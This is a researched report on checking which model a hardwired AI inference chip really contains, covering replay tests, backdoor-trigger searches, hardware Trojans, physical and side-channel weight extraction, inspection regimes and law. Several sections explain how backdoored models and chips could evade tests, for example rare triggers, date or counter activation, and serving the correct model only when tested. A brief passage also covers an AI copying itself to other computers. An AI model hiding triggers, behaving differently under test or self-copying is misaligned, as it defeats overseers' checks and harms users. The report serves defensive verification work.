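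On-chip checks are more useful for protecting a trusted chip from outside tampering. *SILK* (2026) proposes a circuit that checks weights as they arrive from external memory and stops the calculation if someone has changed them. A similar circuit could check the adapters loaded into a hardwired chip. The keys and the checking circuit are inside the chip, so the method can't show that the chip itself is genuine.

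Another approach is to demand a mathematical proof for each reply. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model and an auditor checks randomly chosen replies. FlashProve-Next is meant to let anyone with an ordinary computer confirm that a reply follows from the named model, without seeing its weights. This could be useful for a secret model, because the buyer has no copy to run. However, the proof shows only that somebody has a valid calculation for the reply. The seller could produce it on a different machine, so it would not confirm what the chip contains.

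Such proofs have also been slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, proving one second of the HC1's output would take well over a year.

### What a million matching replies prove

Suppose an inspector sends a million prompts to the chip and the software copy, and every reply matches. If the chip's true mismatch rate is p, the chance of this result is

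(1 − p)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−1,000,000p).

This chance falls to 5 per cent when 1,000,000p is about 3, so the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3 in a million. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had seen no cases of a complication. For a surgeon with more than 30 patients, the upper limit on the risk is 3 divided by the number of patients.

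The test is practical. The chip would need about eight hours to answer a million prompts at 500 tokens per reply. The software copy can check a finished reply in one pass. Karvonen and colleagues say this is often three to five times as fast as generating the reply.

But the limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. An attacker can choose a trigger that would almost never appear in the test. The chip could then match the copy on a million test prompts and still misbehave whenever the trigger appears.

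Replay also can't reveal a trigger already in the claimed weights, because the chip and the copy would give the same harmful reply. Testers have to judge the content of the replies or scan the weights to find such a trigger, although some backdoors are provably undetectable in certain kinds of model.

If exact replay isn't possible, even a difference added by the hardware may be hard to detect, because one bad reply in a million barely changes an average. Looking at the most extreme differences helps. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that made the software pick at random between the two most likely tokens 1 per cent of the time. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, their usual average didn't reliably detect the fault, but a score based only on the largest differences detected it with 10,000 tokens. A well-chosen trigger would appear far less often than this fault did.

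### Searching for the trigger

Trying every possible trigger is realistic only if the trigger is very short. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The table assumes that one chip processes 17,000 tokens per second and that testing a sequence requires processing only the tokens in it.

| Length of trigger | Possible sequences | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 128,256 | 8 seconds |
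| 2 tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 22 days |
| 3 tokens | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 12,000 years |
| 4 tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 2 billion years |

A million chips working together would need about 2,000 years to try every four-token sequence. A chip may read prompts faster than it writes replies, which would shorten the search, but writing the replies would add time that the table leaves out. The table's estimates also apply only if the trigger works whatever else the prompt contains.

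A guided search can do much better than this. BAIT, a scanner from 2025, looks for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that a backdoored model will often complete the attacker's planned sentence when given its first token, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply to several unrelated prompts. The replies vary for most tokens, but the model keeps writing the same sentence when given the right one.

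This reduces the search from 2.7 × 10²⁰ sequences to 128,256 starting tokens. With 20 prompts and 20 tokens per reply, a chip as fast as the HC1 could produce all the text in about 50 minutes. BAIT doesn't need the weights, but it needs the output probabilities and a way to set the first token of the reply. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes BAIT as effective and reports tests on three closed OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service.

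BAIT assumes that the backdoor produces a fixed piece of text. A model that writes insecure code when triggered might write different code each time, so BAIT would have no repeated text to find. Methods that adjust a trigger and its output together often fail to settle on an answer because their measure of progress swings so widely.

Ordinary associations can also mislead a search. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a model that judges whether a review is positive. The word "magnificent" correctly pushes the model towards "positive", so a scanner has to exclude such words.

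Some searches find phrases similar to a trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* examined a Llama 2 model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger from the sleeper-agent work. The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of the suggestions activated the backdoor, but they would give an examiner a good idea of where to look next. An attacker can make this kind of search harder by training the model to ignore phrases that are close to the trigger, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out.

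These searches rely on traces that training leaves in the weights, so an inspector can run them on the software copy. They offer little help if a separate circuit on the chip detects the trigger and supplies the harmful output. Such a circuit can react to one exact input and ignore all similar ones, so the inspector would have no way to narrow the search, which could take as long as the table suggests.

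### Chips that behave differently during a test

The right prompt may still fail to trigger a hidden behaviour if the test takes place at the wrong time. For example, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that a backdoor can depend on the year given in a model's instructions. Testers can check for the simplest version of this by repeating their prompts with different dates.

A counter in the chip's circuitry would be harder to detect by testing. At 17,000 tokens per second, a 40-bit counter advancing once per token would take about two years to reach its limit. A month of testing would end long before then, so the inspector would have to find the counter in the layout or the silicon.

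The system might also recognise the test. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could run the correct model only at temperature zero, because that is the easiest setting to check. Inspectors can reduce this risk by using ordinary prompts and temperatures, with an agreed sampling method and seed. They can also keep testing after delivery by recording real prompts and replaying a random selection. Replaying 1 per cent of the traffic would give them a 1 per cent chance of catching a single triggered reply.

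If exact replay worked, replaying every reply would catch any in which the chip departed from the claimed weights, but often only after the user had received it. It would also use a lot of energy. Taalas says its hardware uses a tenth of the power of conventional GPU systems. If checking a reply on a GPU takes a fifth to a third of the energy of generating it there, the checks would use two to three times as much energy as the chip.

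## How opening a chip changes the risk of weight theft

Photographing a chip's wiring is the most direct way to check its weights, but someone who knows how the wiring encodes the weights could use the same pictures to copy the model.

Weight theft hardly matters for the HC1, because anyone can download its model, Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta. The risk is greater for a secret model, because a hardwired chip holds a permanent copy of the weights that the model's owner can't delete. The buyer still has that copy after the contract ends, as does anyone who later buys, steals or salvages the card. On an ordinary accelerator, the model's owner can keep the weight file encrypted in storage, and the working copy in memory disappears soon after the power goes off.

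A thief can also work from poorer images than an inspector can. If software misreads one in 10,000 of a chip's 8 billion weights, the thief's copy has 800,000 wrong weights but would probably still work. An inspector looking for 30 altered weights would have to pick them out from among 800,000 misread ones. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) similarly found that an attacker can match an image classifier's accuracy without recovering every weight exactly, and that this takes far fewer measurements than an exact copy. The thief may also need only one or a few chips, while an inspector may have to open hundreds.

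### Why some ROMs are easier to read than others

People have been reading ROMs from photographs for decades. Ken Shirriff's *Two dies in one package* describes an IBM memory module from 1971 with two pieces of silicon, each storing 18,432 bits. Under a microscope, each 1 appears as a small oval where the insulating layer is thin enough for the metal above to control a transistor. A 0 has no oval and no transistor. Hackaday's *Decoding a ROM from a Picture of the Chip* (2024) reports that Veniamin Ilmer used a similar method to recover the program in a 1970s Texas Instruments calculator chip from a photograph.

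Someone who can see a chip's bits may still be unable to interpret them. Shirriff had to guess whether an oval meant 1 or 0, couldn't tell what order the bits were in, and never found out what the data was for. One check succeeded, since each group of nine bits contained an odd number of 1s, as it should if the ninth bit was there to detect errors. The HC1 stores roughly a million times as many bits, in a format that Taalas hasn't published.

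Other ROMs look blank until they are specially treated. *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (Kömmerling and Kuhn, 1999) compares two kinds of smartcard ROM. In one, the presence or absence of a connection in the silicon encodes each bit, and the pattern is obvious once the layers above are removed. In the other, dopants change the voltage at which certain transistors switch on. The transistors all have the same shape, so the bits become visible only after a chemical stain colours the doped regions differently.

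How easily a ROM can be read therefore depends on which physical feature distinguishes a 1 from a 0. The HC1's weights must affect the shapes in its two changeable metal layers, so good images of those layers should show the weights. The same is true of the HNLPU's upper wiring. This would make both designs easier to inspect and to copy than a ROM that stores its data in dopants.

A type of memory may be readable even if its seller claims otherwise. Vendors had long described antifuses, a type of memory that a chip maker writes once after manufacture, as "high security" and much harder to read than mask ROM. But in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) read the bits from a widely used antifuse design with a technique that chip companies normally use to find faults.

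### How much would it cost to copy a hardwired model?

Li estimates that putting a model in the Immutable Tensor Architecture would raise the cost of extracting it from $2,000 to more than $50,000. No such chip exists, so the estimate is untested, and the paper's figures are inconsistent. It puts the cost of copying an ordinary weight file at $2,000 in one place, $1,000 in another and nothing in a third, where the thief uses free software and finishes within an hour. It gives the increase as 25-fold in one passage and 50- to 500-fold in another.

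The $50,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the work the paper describes. Li expects physical extraction to take experts three to six months and puts rent for a suitable laboratory at $5,000 to $10,000 a day. Renting it every working day would cost between about $325,000 (65 days at the lower rate) and $1.3 million (130 days at the higher rate), while $50,000 would cover five to ten days. The figure could still be right if the team spent nearly all of its time analysing pictures elsewhere, but then it leaves out several months of expert wages.

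The estimate of three to six months may also be too short. Li takes it from work on cryptographic chips, where an analyst has to understand a circuit but doesn't have to read a billion values from it. The 2023 electron-microscope study allows a rough comparison, because its newest chip used a 28-nanometre process, as Li's would. At the speed of that study, a single microscope would need about 811 days of continuous work to photograph one layer of Li's smallest chip (520 square millimetres). At Li's daily rates, that would cost between $4 million and $8 million. The version with 7 billion weights has about seven times the area, spread over eight chips.

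The true cost could be much lower. The researchers in 2023 were not trying to work quickly or cheaply, and a thief who can accept some errors could use coarser pictures. A regular grid of ROM cells is easier for software to read than Li's irregular logic, and wide upper wiring like the HNLPU's needs less magnification than small transistors. IOActive (2024), a security company whose researchers also did the antifuse work, says reading a ROM depends heavily on skill and can be very cheap on old chips. Thieves can also rent the equipment. Kömmerling and Kuhn noted in 1999 that companies worldwide rented out advanced chip-editing machines for a few hundred dollars an hour.

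Smaller features, more layers and an undisclosed encoding would all raise the cost of extracting the weights. But the encoding protects the model only while it stays secret, and one employee could leak it. An employee who leaked the layout file would also save the thief the microscope work.

An extraction cost of several million dollars may not deter the theft of a valuable model. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) cites an estimate of over $100 million for training models such as GPT-4, and Li recommends extra protection for models that cost more than $50 million to train. A thief also pays for extraction only once. According to Kömmerling and Kuhn, from about 1994 pirates reverse-engineered almost every type of smartcard processor in European pay-TV systems and sold clone cards, and the industry had to replace its security technology several times.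 Time protects AI models better than it protected pay television, because a thief who needs two years to copy a chip may end up with a model that is worse than the free ones available by then.

### What side channels have revealed

A thief might try to recover the weights without a microscope by measuring the power use or electromagnetic signals of a working chip. Researchers have recovered some weights this way from ordinary hardware, but far fewer than a language model contains.

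In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) measured the electromagnetic signals of two small Nvidia computers running an image classifier. They recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers on one device and 316 from the first layer on the other. The larger number is about one parameter for every 840,000 of the HC1's 8 billion weights. Recovering each weight from the prepared measurements took five or six minutes of computing. At five minutes each, the HC1's weights would take one machine about 76,000 years, though many machines could share the work. The team lacked the resources to extract even the whole image classifier, which has millions of parameters, but thought that a state or a large company could.

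The attack in *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) recovered the settings of each layer of a model, such as its type and size, from a Google accelerator with a success rate of 99.91 per cent, but it did not recover any weights. The attacker must also be able to load other models onto the same device for comparison, which nobody can do on a chip that holds a single fixed model.

Language models have received less attention. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recorded signals from a desktop graphics card running Llama 3.2 1B, using an antenna a metre away behind a sheet of glass. They assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights in a group of eight. With 2 million recordings, they could then rank the eighth weight's true value high among 5,106 candidates. Some information about the weights can therefore be picked up at that distance, but the researchers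 say that exploiting it is not yet practical and that extracting a full model remains difficult even from close range.

*Kraken* also points out that many companies use an openly published model with a secret adapter, so a thief would need only the adapter. This applies to the HC1, whose fixed weights are public but whose customers may load private adapters. Even so, the adapter in the earlier single-layer example has about 131,000 weights, nearly 14 times the number of parameters *BarraCUDA* recovered.

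#### The obstacles to copying a whole network

Qaiss and colleagues used simulations to test how well these attacks could work on complete, trained networks. At first, they gave the attacker noise-free measurements. Under those conditions, an attacker can recover a key for AES, a standard cipher, from fewer than ten measurements. Making a working copy of a small eight-layer network took 5,000 measurements, and an 11-layer network took 20,000. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 measurements were not enough, and computing for the attempt cost more than $5,000.

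The number of measurements grew exponentially with the number of layers. Ciphers scramble their data thoroughly, so different inputs produce very different values inside the circuit. But an image classifier gradually discards detail, so the values in its later layers are more uniform and an attacker can learn less from them. Rounding can also make two candidate weights produce the same result.

Realistic noise made the attack much harder. The team set the noise to match the *BarraCUDA* experiments and simulated 12.24 million measurements of a trained classifier. The attack exactly recovered 33.9 per cent of the weights in the first layer and 1.74 per cent in the second. Qaiss and colleagues conclude that current methods are unlikely to scale to large language models and that copying a whole model will take new techniques.

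According to one paper, no known attack has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from a small device. But Mohammadi and colleagues credit the NNLeak method with extracting full networks from AI accelerators. Both statements could be true if those networks were small or simple. Neither paper describes an attack that recovered anywhere near billions of weights.

Nobody has published such an attack on a hardwired language model, and it is unclear whether one would be easier. Qaiss and colleagues studied floating-point arithmetic and suggest that whole-number arithmetic, which Li's design uses, may present fewer obstacles. Li warns that fixed weights produce repeatable power signatures, so an attacker with physical access could collect millions of recordings and might need less than $50,000. But a chip that does many calculations at once mixes their signals, which makes each weight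 harder to isolate.

Users' text may be at risk sooner than the weights, because there is much less data to recover. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) investigates whether an attacker near a device can use its electromagnetic signals to recover what the user typed and what the model replied. The risk to users' text would remain even if the weights were public.

### Does hardwiring prevent remote theft?

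Hardwiring does make weights harder to steal over a network. An intruder who breaks into a server that uses ordinary accelerators can look for the weight file and send it elsewhere. If a server holds the weights only as wiring, and its chips have no command to read them out, there is no file to copy. An AI system that tried to copy itself to another computer would face the same obstacle. Some supporters therefore argue that running AI only on hardwired chips would reduce the risk of self-copying to almost zero.

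Critics reply that blocking one route does not justify such a strong claim, and the way these chips are made supports them, because every hardwired model starts as a file. The developer has the original weights, the chip designer has the rounded weights, and the foundry and mask shop have a layout from which someone who knew the encoding could recover the rounded weights. An intruder could attack any of these companies without access to a chip. The developer will probably also keep a copy on ordinary computers to make the next version.

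Verification creates more copies of the quantised weights, because inspectors need them for several of their checks. A regulator holding these files for several secret models would be an attractive target for thieves.

The buyer of a chip can also imitate the model without extracting its weights, by training another model on its answers. The new model may be good enough to compete with the original, even though it is not an exact copy. A company that offers its model only over the internet can limit the number of questions and close suspicious accounts, but it can't do either for a chip in somebody else's building. At 17,000 tokens per second, one HC1 could produce about 1.5 billion tokens of training text a day.

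Hardwiring therefore protects a secret model best when the chips stay in the owner's data centres. Selling them makes theft over the network somewhat harder but lets every buyer try to extract the weights physically.

### Protections against copying and what they cost an inspector

Chip designers can make copying harder in several ways, most of which also make inspection harder. One is camouflage, in which circuits with different functions look alike. For example, a designer can include a permanent connection that looks like a transistor, or a gate that appears to use three inputs but ignores one. A thief who relies on images of the chip will reconstruct a circuit that doesn't work properly.

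Camouflaging a chip means deliberately using the kind of lookalike cells that caused trouble in the electron-microscope studies. The seller could tell an inspector which function each cell should have, but the inspector still couldn't see whether the foundry had made the right version. Images that reveal dopants might show which version it made, but a well-equipped thief could take the same images.

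Camouflaging the weights themselves could also be expensive. If the difference between two weights were hidden in the dopants, every new model would need new masks for the transistor layers, not just for a few metal layers.

#### Splitting the work between factories

In split manufacturing, one foundry makes the transistors and lower wiring and a second company adds the upper layers, so the first foundry never receives the complete design. This would suit the HNLPU because its weights are all in upper metal layers, which the first foundry could work without seeing. Someone at that foundry would also find it harder to design a useful Trojan without knowing how the circuits connect.

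Split manufacturing doesn't protect against a buyer who opens the chip, because the finished chip still contains everything. An inspector can also still compare the chip with the full layout, so split manufacturing is more compatible with verification than camouflage is. However, someone has to guard the unfinished wafers between factories, and an inspector who finds an unexpected change has two manufacturers to investigate.

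#### Tamper response

Some security chips have sensors or a fine mesh of wires that detect an attempt to open them, and they erase their keys in response. This could protect an adapter in the HC1's rewritable SRAM, but the fixed weights would survive because the chip can't erase its own wiring. The sensors also need power, perhaps from a battery, to react while the chip is unplugged.

Kömmerling and Kuhn distinguish between tamper evidence, which shows that someone has interfered with a device, and tamper resistance, which stops an attacker from getting the secret. Evidence is often enough for a bank card, because the bank can cancel its keys. Nobody can cancel a set of weights, so the owner of a secret model needs resistance. A buyer worried about swapped chips may be satisfied with evidence, such as a seal that breaks when someone opens the package. A mesh that erases the adapter would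 hinder that buyer's inspector, who may need to expose the silicon for infrared photographs while the chip still works.

#### Hiding the electrical signals

Designers can also make side channels less informative. *BarraCUDA* suggests shuffling the order of the multiplications, or masking, which mixes random numbers into the calculation so the signals no longer follow the real data. Both slow the chip down. Li estimates that masking and added electrical noise would increase chip area and power use by 10 to 20 per cent. They would also weaken one of the few checks an inspector can make on every chip. If random numbers change the power readings each time, the inspector can't easily compare a chip's signature before and after shipping.

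#### Inspecting without seeing the weights

An inspector can do some checks without learning a secret model. For example, the owner of an HNLPU could let an inspector photograph the logic cells from behind while keeping the upper wiring private. The HC1's layout might allow this too, depending on how its ROM cells work. Li's architecture would not, because its logic cells are part of the weights.

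The private layers could still contain the wrong model or a few altered weights, so the owner must either find a laboratory it trusts to photograph them or ask buyers to accept them without inspection.

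## Who could carry out the checks, and what they would need

Anyone testing all three claims about a chip needs the quantised weights, the layout with an explanation of its encoding, randomly chosen sample chips, and a reference simulator, which is the exact software copy used in replay tests. The seller and the foundry control most of these, and different parties have different means of getting them.

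| | Ordinary buyer | Large buyer with contract rights | Laboratory under a secrecy agreement | Regulator with legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised weights | Only if published | Yes, if the contract says so | Yes, if the owner agrees | Yes, from companies within its reach |
| Layout | No | Unlikely | Yes, if the foundry also agrees | Probably, but a foreign foundry may refuse |
| Sample chips | Only its own purchases | Random choice from its deliveries | Whatever the client supplies | Can demand them before approval |
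| Reference simulator | Only if published | Yes, if the contract says so | Could build or check one | Could demand one |
| Weights claim | Partly, using the original weights | As far as scanning methods allow | As far as scanning methods allow | As far as scanning methods allow |
| Layout claim | No | No | Yes | Through a laboratory |
| Silicon claim | No | Partly, by comparing chips with each other | On the chips it opens | Through a laboratory |

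An ordinary buyer of a chip with an open model can scan the published weights for triggers and compare the chip's replies with those of a software copy. The comparison could reveal that the chip contains a completely different model. But without the quantised weights, the buyer can't tell whether a small difference comes from rounding or from tampering.

A company that orders a hundred thousand chips can negotiate for the weights and a simulator before it signs. The layout is harder to get because the seller may not be free to share it. Foundries give designers a process design kit, which contains the cell library and rules for one manufacturing process. According to *ZTEE*, an article by the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, the confidentiality agreements for these kits also cover layouts made with them. The most advanced process it lists with a public kit is 130 nanometres, whereas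 the HC1 uses a 6-nanometre process. The seller may also need permission from the suppliers of any design blocks it bought.

The realistic option for a large buyer is therefore to pay a laboratory that the seller and the foundry both accept. Flashbots suggests that a foundry could give several verifiers the layout and the design kit. Each would publicly confirm that the layout follows from a published circuit description and that pictures of a real chip match the layout. Other inspectors could then use those pictures as a reference without seeing the layout. One honest verifier would be enough to expose a false statement, but the foundry would choose the verifiers. Flashbots also warns that a foundry that keeps its layouts secret may object to such pictures being published, and might refuse to work with designers who allow it.

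A regulator can block a chip's sale until the seller cooperates. This gives it more leverage than a buyer has, but only over companies that want to sell in its market. For the HC1, a US regulator could deal directly with AMD but would have less power over TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Few regulators are likely to own the microscopes either, so most would probably hire the same laboratories.

### Smart-card laboratories

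Independent laboratories already examine secret chip designs under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Smart card manufacturers use it to show that their chips protect keys and other secrets.

The developer first writes a Security Target, which states what the product is, which threats it faces and how it should resist them. The laboratory then checks the product against that document. Under CCDB's *The Application of CC to Integrated Circuits* (2009), the evaluator gets the complete implementation and layout in the form the designers use, and may have to examine them with the designers' own software. At EAL4, a commonly used assurance level, the evaluator checks selected parts of the implementation. The developer has to show the mask plans only in certain cases, such as when the evaluator needs them to investigate a weakness.

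The evaluator also repeats some of the developer's tests and adds new ones, including tests on finished chips. If the equipment exists only at the factory, the evaluator can watch the manufacturer run the tests instead. Site inspections can cover the design centre, the mask maker, the foundry, the test site and the packaging company.

The closest precedent for checking a hardwired model chip is how evaluators check mask ROM in smart cards. ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements for Security Evaluations of Smart Cards and Similar Devices* (2023) describes how the chip manufacturer can receive a program from a software company, turn it into a ROM image and send the mask files to a mask maker. The foundry can't repeat production for the evaluator, so CCDB requires the evaluator to audit the records and procedures that ensure the masks come from the correct image and belong to the correct version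 of the chip. An evaluator could do the same for a model by tracing the hash of the quantised weights to the mask files for the HC1's two changeable layers. This should catch an accidental mix-up, but it would be weaker against a dishonest factory because the factory keeps the records.

CCDB's rules could also let someone alter the masks unnoticed. The evaluator may not have to visit the mask maker if delivery procedures, tests and confidentiality agreements provide enough assurance. The same exception applies to outside design centres that supply standard processor or memory cells. These exceptions may be reasonable for a smart card whose main threat is a thief with a stolen card, but a buyer worried about hardware Trojans would want those sites visited.

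ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, requires laboratories that evaluate smart cards to own most of the necessary equipment, including electron microscopes, lasers and tools for measuring side channels. Their staff must know what ROM cells look like in silicon and how to remove a chip's package and metal layers. These skills would transfer well to model chips. However, evaluators use them mainly to look for ways to attack a chip, and neither document requires them to compare every cell or ROM bit with the layout.

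Scale is a further problem, because smart-card programs typically take up well under a few megabytes, while 8 billion weights of 3 bits each take up about 3 gigabytes. CCDB suggests that developers can demonstrate thorough testing by showing that their tests switched every connection in a module. It acknowledges that this is difficult for some circuits, such as a timer that runs for 24 hours. Such tests would also be unlikely to find a Trojan that stays inactive for two years, because the developer's list of connections to test would not include the Trojan's.

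A certificate for a model chip would mean little unless its Security Target named the exact quantised weights. Common Criteria also has Protection Profiles, which set shared requirements for a class of products, but nobody appears to have published one for hardwired model chips. Even with a good profile, other specialists would have to check the claim about the weights, because smart-card laboratories don't normally search language models for triggers.

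At higher levels, Common Criteria requires developers to protect the confidentiality of their designs, and Flashbots argues that this rewards secrecy. However, CCDB's rules require only the necessary level of protection, and they don't require confidentiality for open-source software. A seller could therefore publish the quantised weights of an open model and still have the chip evaluated.

### Gaming regulators

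Regulators of slot machines face a similar problem, because a manufacturer or casino could profit from a machine that secretly departs from its approved program. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026) prohibits distributing a new gaming device in the state without approval, except for a supervised field test. The regulator can demand two working models, take them apart and destroy electronic components, and the manufacturer must pay for the inspection. The regulator's laboratory then writes an explanation of how the device works, which the manufacturer must correct or certify under penalty of perjury.

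A manufacturer submitting a gaming device in Nevada first needs a certificate from a registered independent laboratory. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026) also require hardware schematics and a full technical description of every control program, the software that determines whether a player wins. The minimum deposit for a new device is $13,000, which pays for 65 hours of inspection at the standard rate of $200 an hour. At that rate, the roughly 30,500 hours needed to photograph one layer of an HC1 would cost about $6.1 million.

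After approval, inspectors check gaming machines by hashing their programs. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) require a machine to check its programs against the approved versions whenever it starts up, and to refuse to run an invalid one. An inspector can also request a hash. The machine must support both plain SHA-1 and HMAC SHA-1, which mixes in a key. An inspector could change the key each time so that the machine can't reuse a stored answer. SHA-1 is a poor choice for a new system, because researchers showed in 2017 that they could make two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

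These hashes have the same weakness as a chip's own checksum, because the machine being checked produces them. The Queensland Office of Liquor and Gaming Regulation's *Program Storage Device Verification* partly addresses this by combining the hashes with checks in which an inspector reads a memory chip in separate equipment. Nobody can read the HC1's ROM this way, because it is part of the same piece of silicon as the circuits that use it.

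Two samples would also be too few if an attacker had altered only 1 per cent of a batch of model chips, because both would be clean about 98 per cent of the time. An AI regulator would still benefit from a power like Nevada's to demand and destroy samples, especially if the regulator chose the chips itself. The perjury rule would also help, because it would make a named company legally responsible for its description of the encoding and the circuits around the ROM.

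Inspectors can be dishonest as well. In the 1990s Ronald Harris, a computer specialist at Nevada's gaming regulator, used the equipment for checking slot machines to install hidden code in them. The altered machines paid out when someone inserted coins in a particular sequence. To guard against this kind of tampering, a model-chip regulator would need more than one team to handle the samples and the reference files.

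### Trusted electronics for warhead inspections

Arms-control researchers have worked on a harder version of the problem, in which neither side trusts the other. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead before its owner dismantles it. Full measurements of the warhead's radiation would reveal secrets about its design, so the owner can't let the inspector see them.

The usual proposal is an information barrier, a device that analyses the radiation and displays only "pass" or "fail". The owner must be sure that it doesn't leak the measurements, and the inspector that it contains no hidden switch. According to Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), a state that builds the device and controls the inspection could make it display "pass" at will. Kütt and Glaser (2019) report in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified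 dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that no system had satisfied both sides after about thirty years of research.

Researchers built a prototype for warhead inspections from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, each large enough to study under an ordinary microscope, and enthusiasts have reconstructed its complete circuit from photographs. The chip's designers in the 1970s had no reason to add a backdoor for cheating in warhead inspections.

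The prototype counts gamma rays at different energies and sorts 262,144 of them into 12 groups. It then compares the result with a template recorded from a trusted reference object, using

χ² = Σᵢ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ,

where Mᵢ is the measured count in group i and Tᵢ is the template's count. A large total means that the objects differ. Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt source as the genuine object and added a weak caesium source to imitate a false one. Across 150 measurements of each, the totals were clearly separate, and a measurement took two to three minutes. They didn't test a real warhead, and the parties to a treaty would have to negotiate the pass mark.

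Someone would also have to confirm that the 6502 in the device was genuine. Kütt and Glaser planned to investigate whether X-ray microscopy could do this, or whether proving the processor's age would be enough.

A buyer can't run a modern language model on an old or simple chip. The HC1 has more than 12 million times as many transistors as the 6502, and its designers know exactly what it is for. But a simple processor might help inspectors check the weights while keeping them secret. A laboratory could recover the weights from pictures of a chip and feed them to an information barrier built around such a processor, which would compare them with the owner's list and display only whether they matched.

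The comparison itself needs little computation. A 6502 running at 1 megahertz and spending 20 clock cycles on each byte would go through 3 gigabytes of weights in about 17 hours. At the same speed, it would need about 28 years to go through the 40 tebibytes of pictures for one layer, even before any image analysis. Modern computers would therefore have to turn the pictures into weights, and both sides would have to trust those computers.

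### Checks between rival states

Most proposals for AI treaties assume that chips load their weights from memory. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit suggested that AI chips could occasionally record evidence of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and compare the records with the training runs the developer had declared. On a hardwired chip, the fixed weights never pass through rewritable memory, so the chip could record little except adapters. Inspectors would have to examine the wiring instead, but they wouldn't need to worry that someone would load different fixed weights the next day.

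Flashbots describes a procedure for commercial security chips that states could adapt. Public random numbers determine which verifier inspects each chip, so a manufacturer can't send altered chips to a friendly verifier. A second verifier checks any reported Trojan, and some of the chips that pass also get a second inspection. The organisers can include deliberately faulty chips to catch verifiers who don't do the inspections. Chips go to buyers at random, which makes it harder to target one customer.

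The procedure needs an inspection method that doesn't destroy the chip, but no such method can yet check all of a large chip's wiring. Delayering destroys the chip, which makes it hard to prove afterwards that the pictures came from it. If the two sides are rivals, a state could therefore falsely accuse a manufacturer of inserting a Trojan. The risk would be smaller if both sides watched the chip being opened and kept their own copies of the pictures.

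Faster inspection would help every party. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set up the RAVEN programme (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics) with the goal of imaging and reconstructing every layer of a square centimetre of a 10-nanometre chip within 25 days. At that speed, a chip as large as the HC1 would take about 204 days. No published scan of similarly fine circuitry is nearly that fast, and IARPA does not appear to have announced that any team met the target. The US Defense Department accredits trusted suppliers of sensitive chips, but accreditation is evidence about a company's people and procedures and doesn't show what is in a particular chip.

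### What the law requires

None of the main AI and product-security laws appears to require a seller to prove which model a chip physically contains.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including the model's architecture and number of parameters. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. The European Commission can request access to a model to evaluate it. For AI systems in high-risk uses, the Act requires measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and tampered models. These rules are relevant to the weights claim, and an official could use them to ask for evidence about a chip, but they don't set out a test for comparing silicon with a layout or a list of weights.

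The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that connect to other devices or networks, which would probably include a card with a hardwired model chip. Most of its obligations apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, check components from other companies and protect programs and data from unauthorised changes. They must also make it possible to fix vulnerabilities through security updates, where applicable. Manufacturers could find this difficult if nobody can update the chip's weights, although it is unclear whether a hidden trigger in a model would count as a vulnerability under the Act.

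Manufacturers can assess many products themselves, but stricter procedures apply to certain security-related products. A draft European standard, *prEN 50764:2026*, would let makers of smart cards and similar secure chips use Common Criteria evaluations to show that they meet the Act. It covers chips that conform to particular Protection Profiles, so it does not give makers of AI accelerators a ready-made way to do the same.

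In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers of very large AI models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law requires a chip maker to show that its silicon matches a developer's weights. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, concerns the location of exported AI chips. A buyer who wants proof of which model a chip contains would therefore have to ask for it in the contract.
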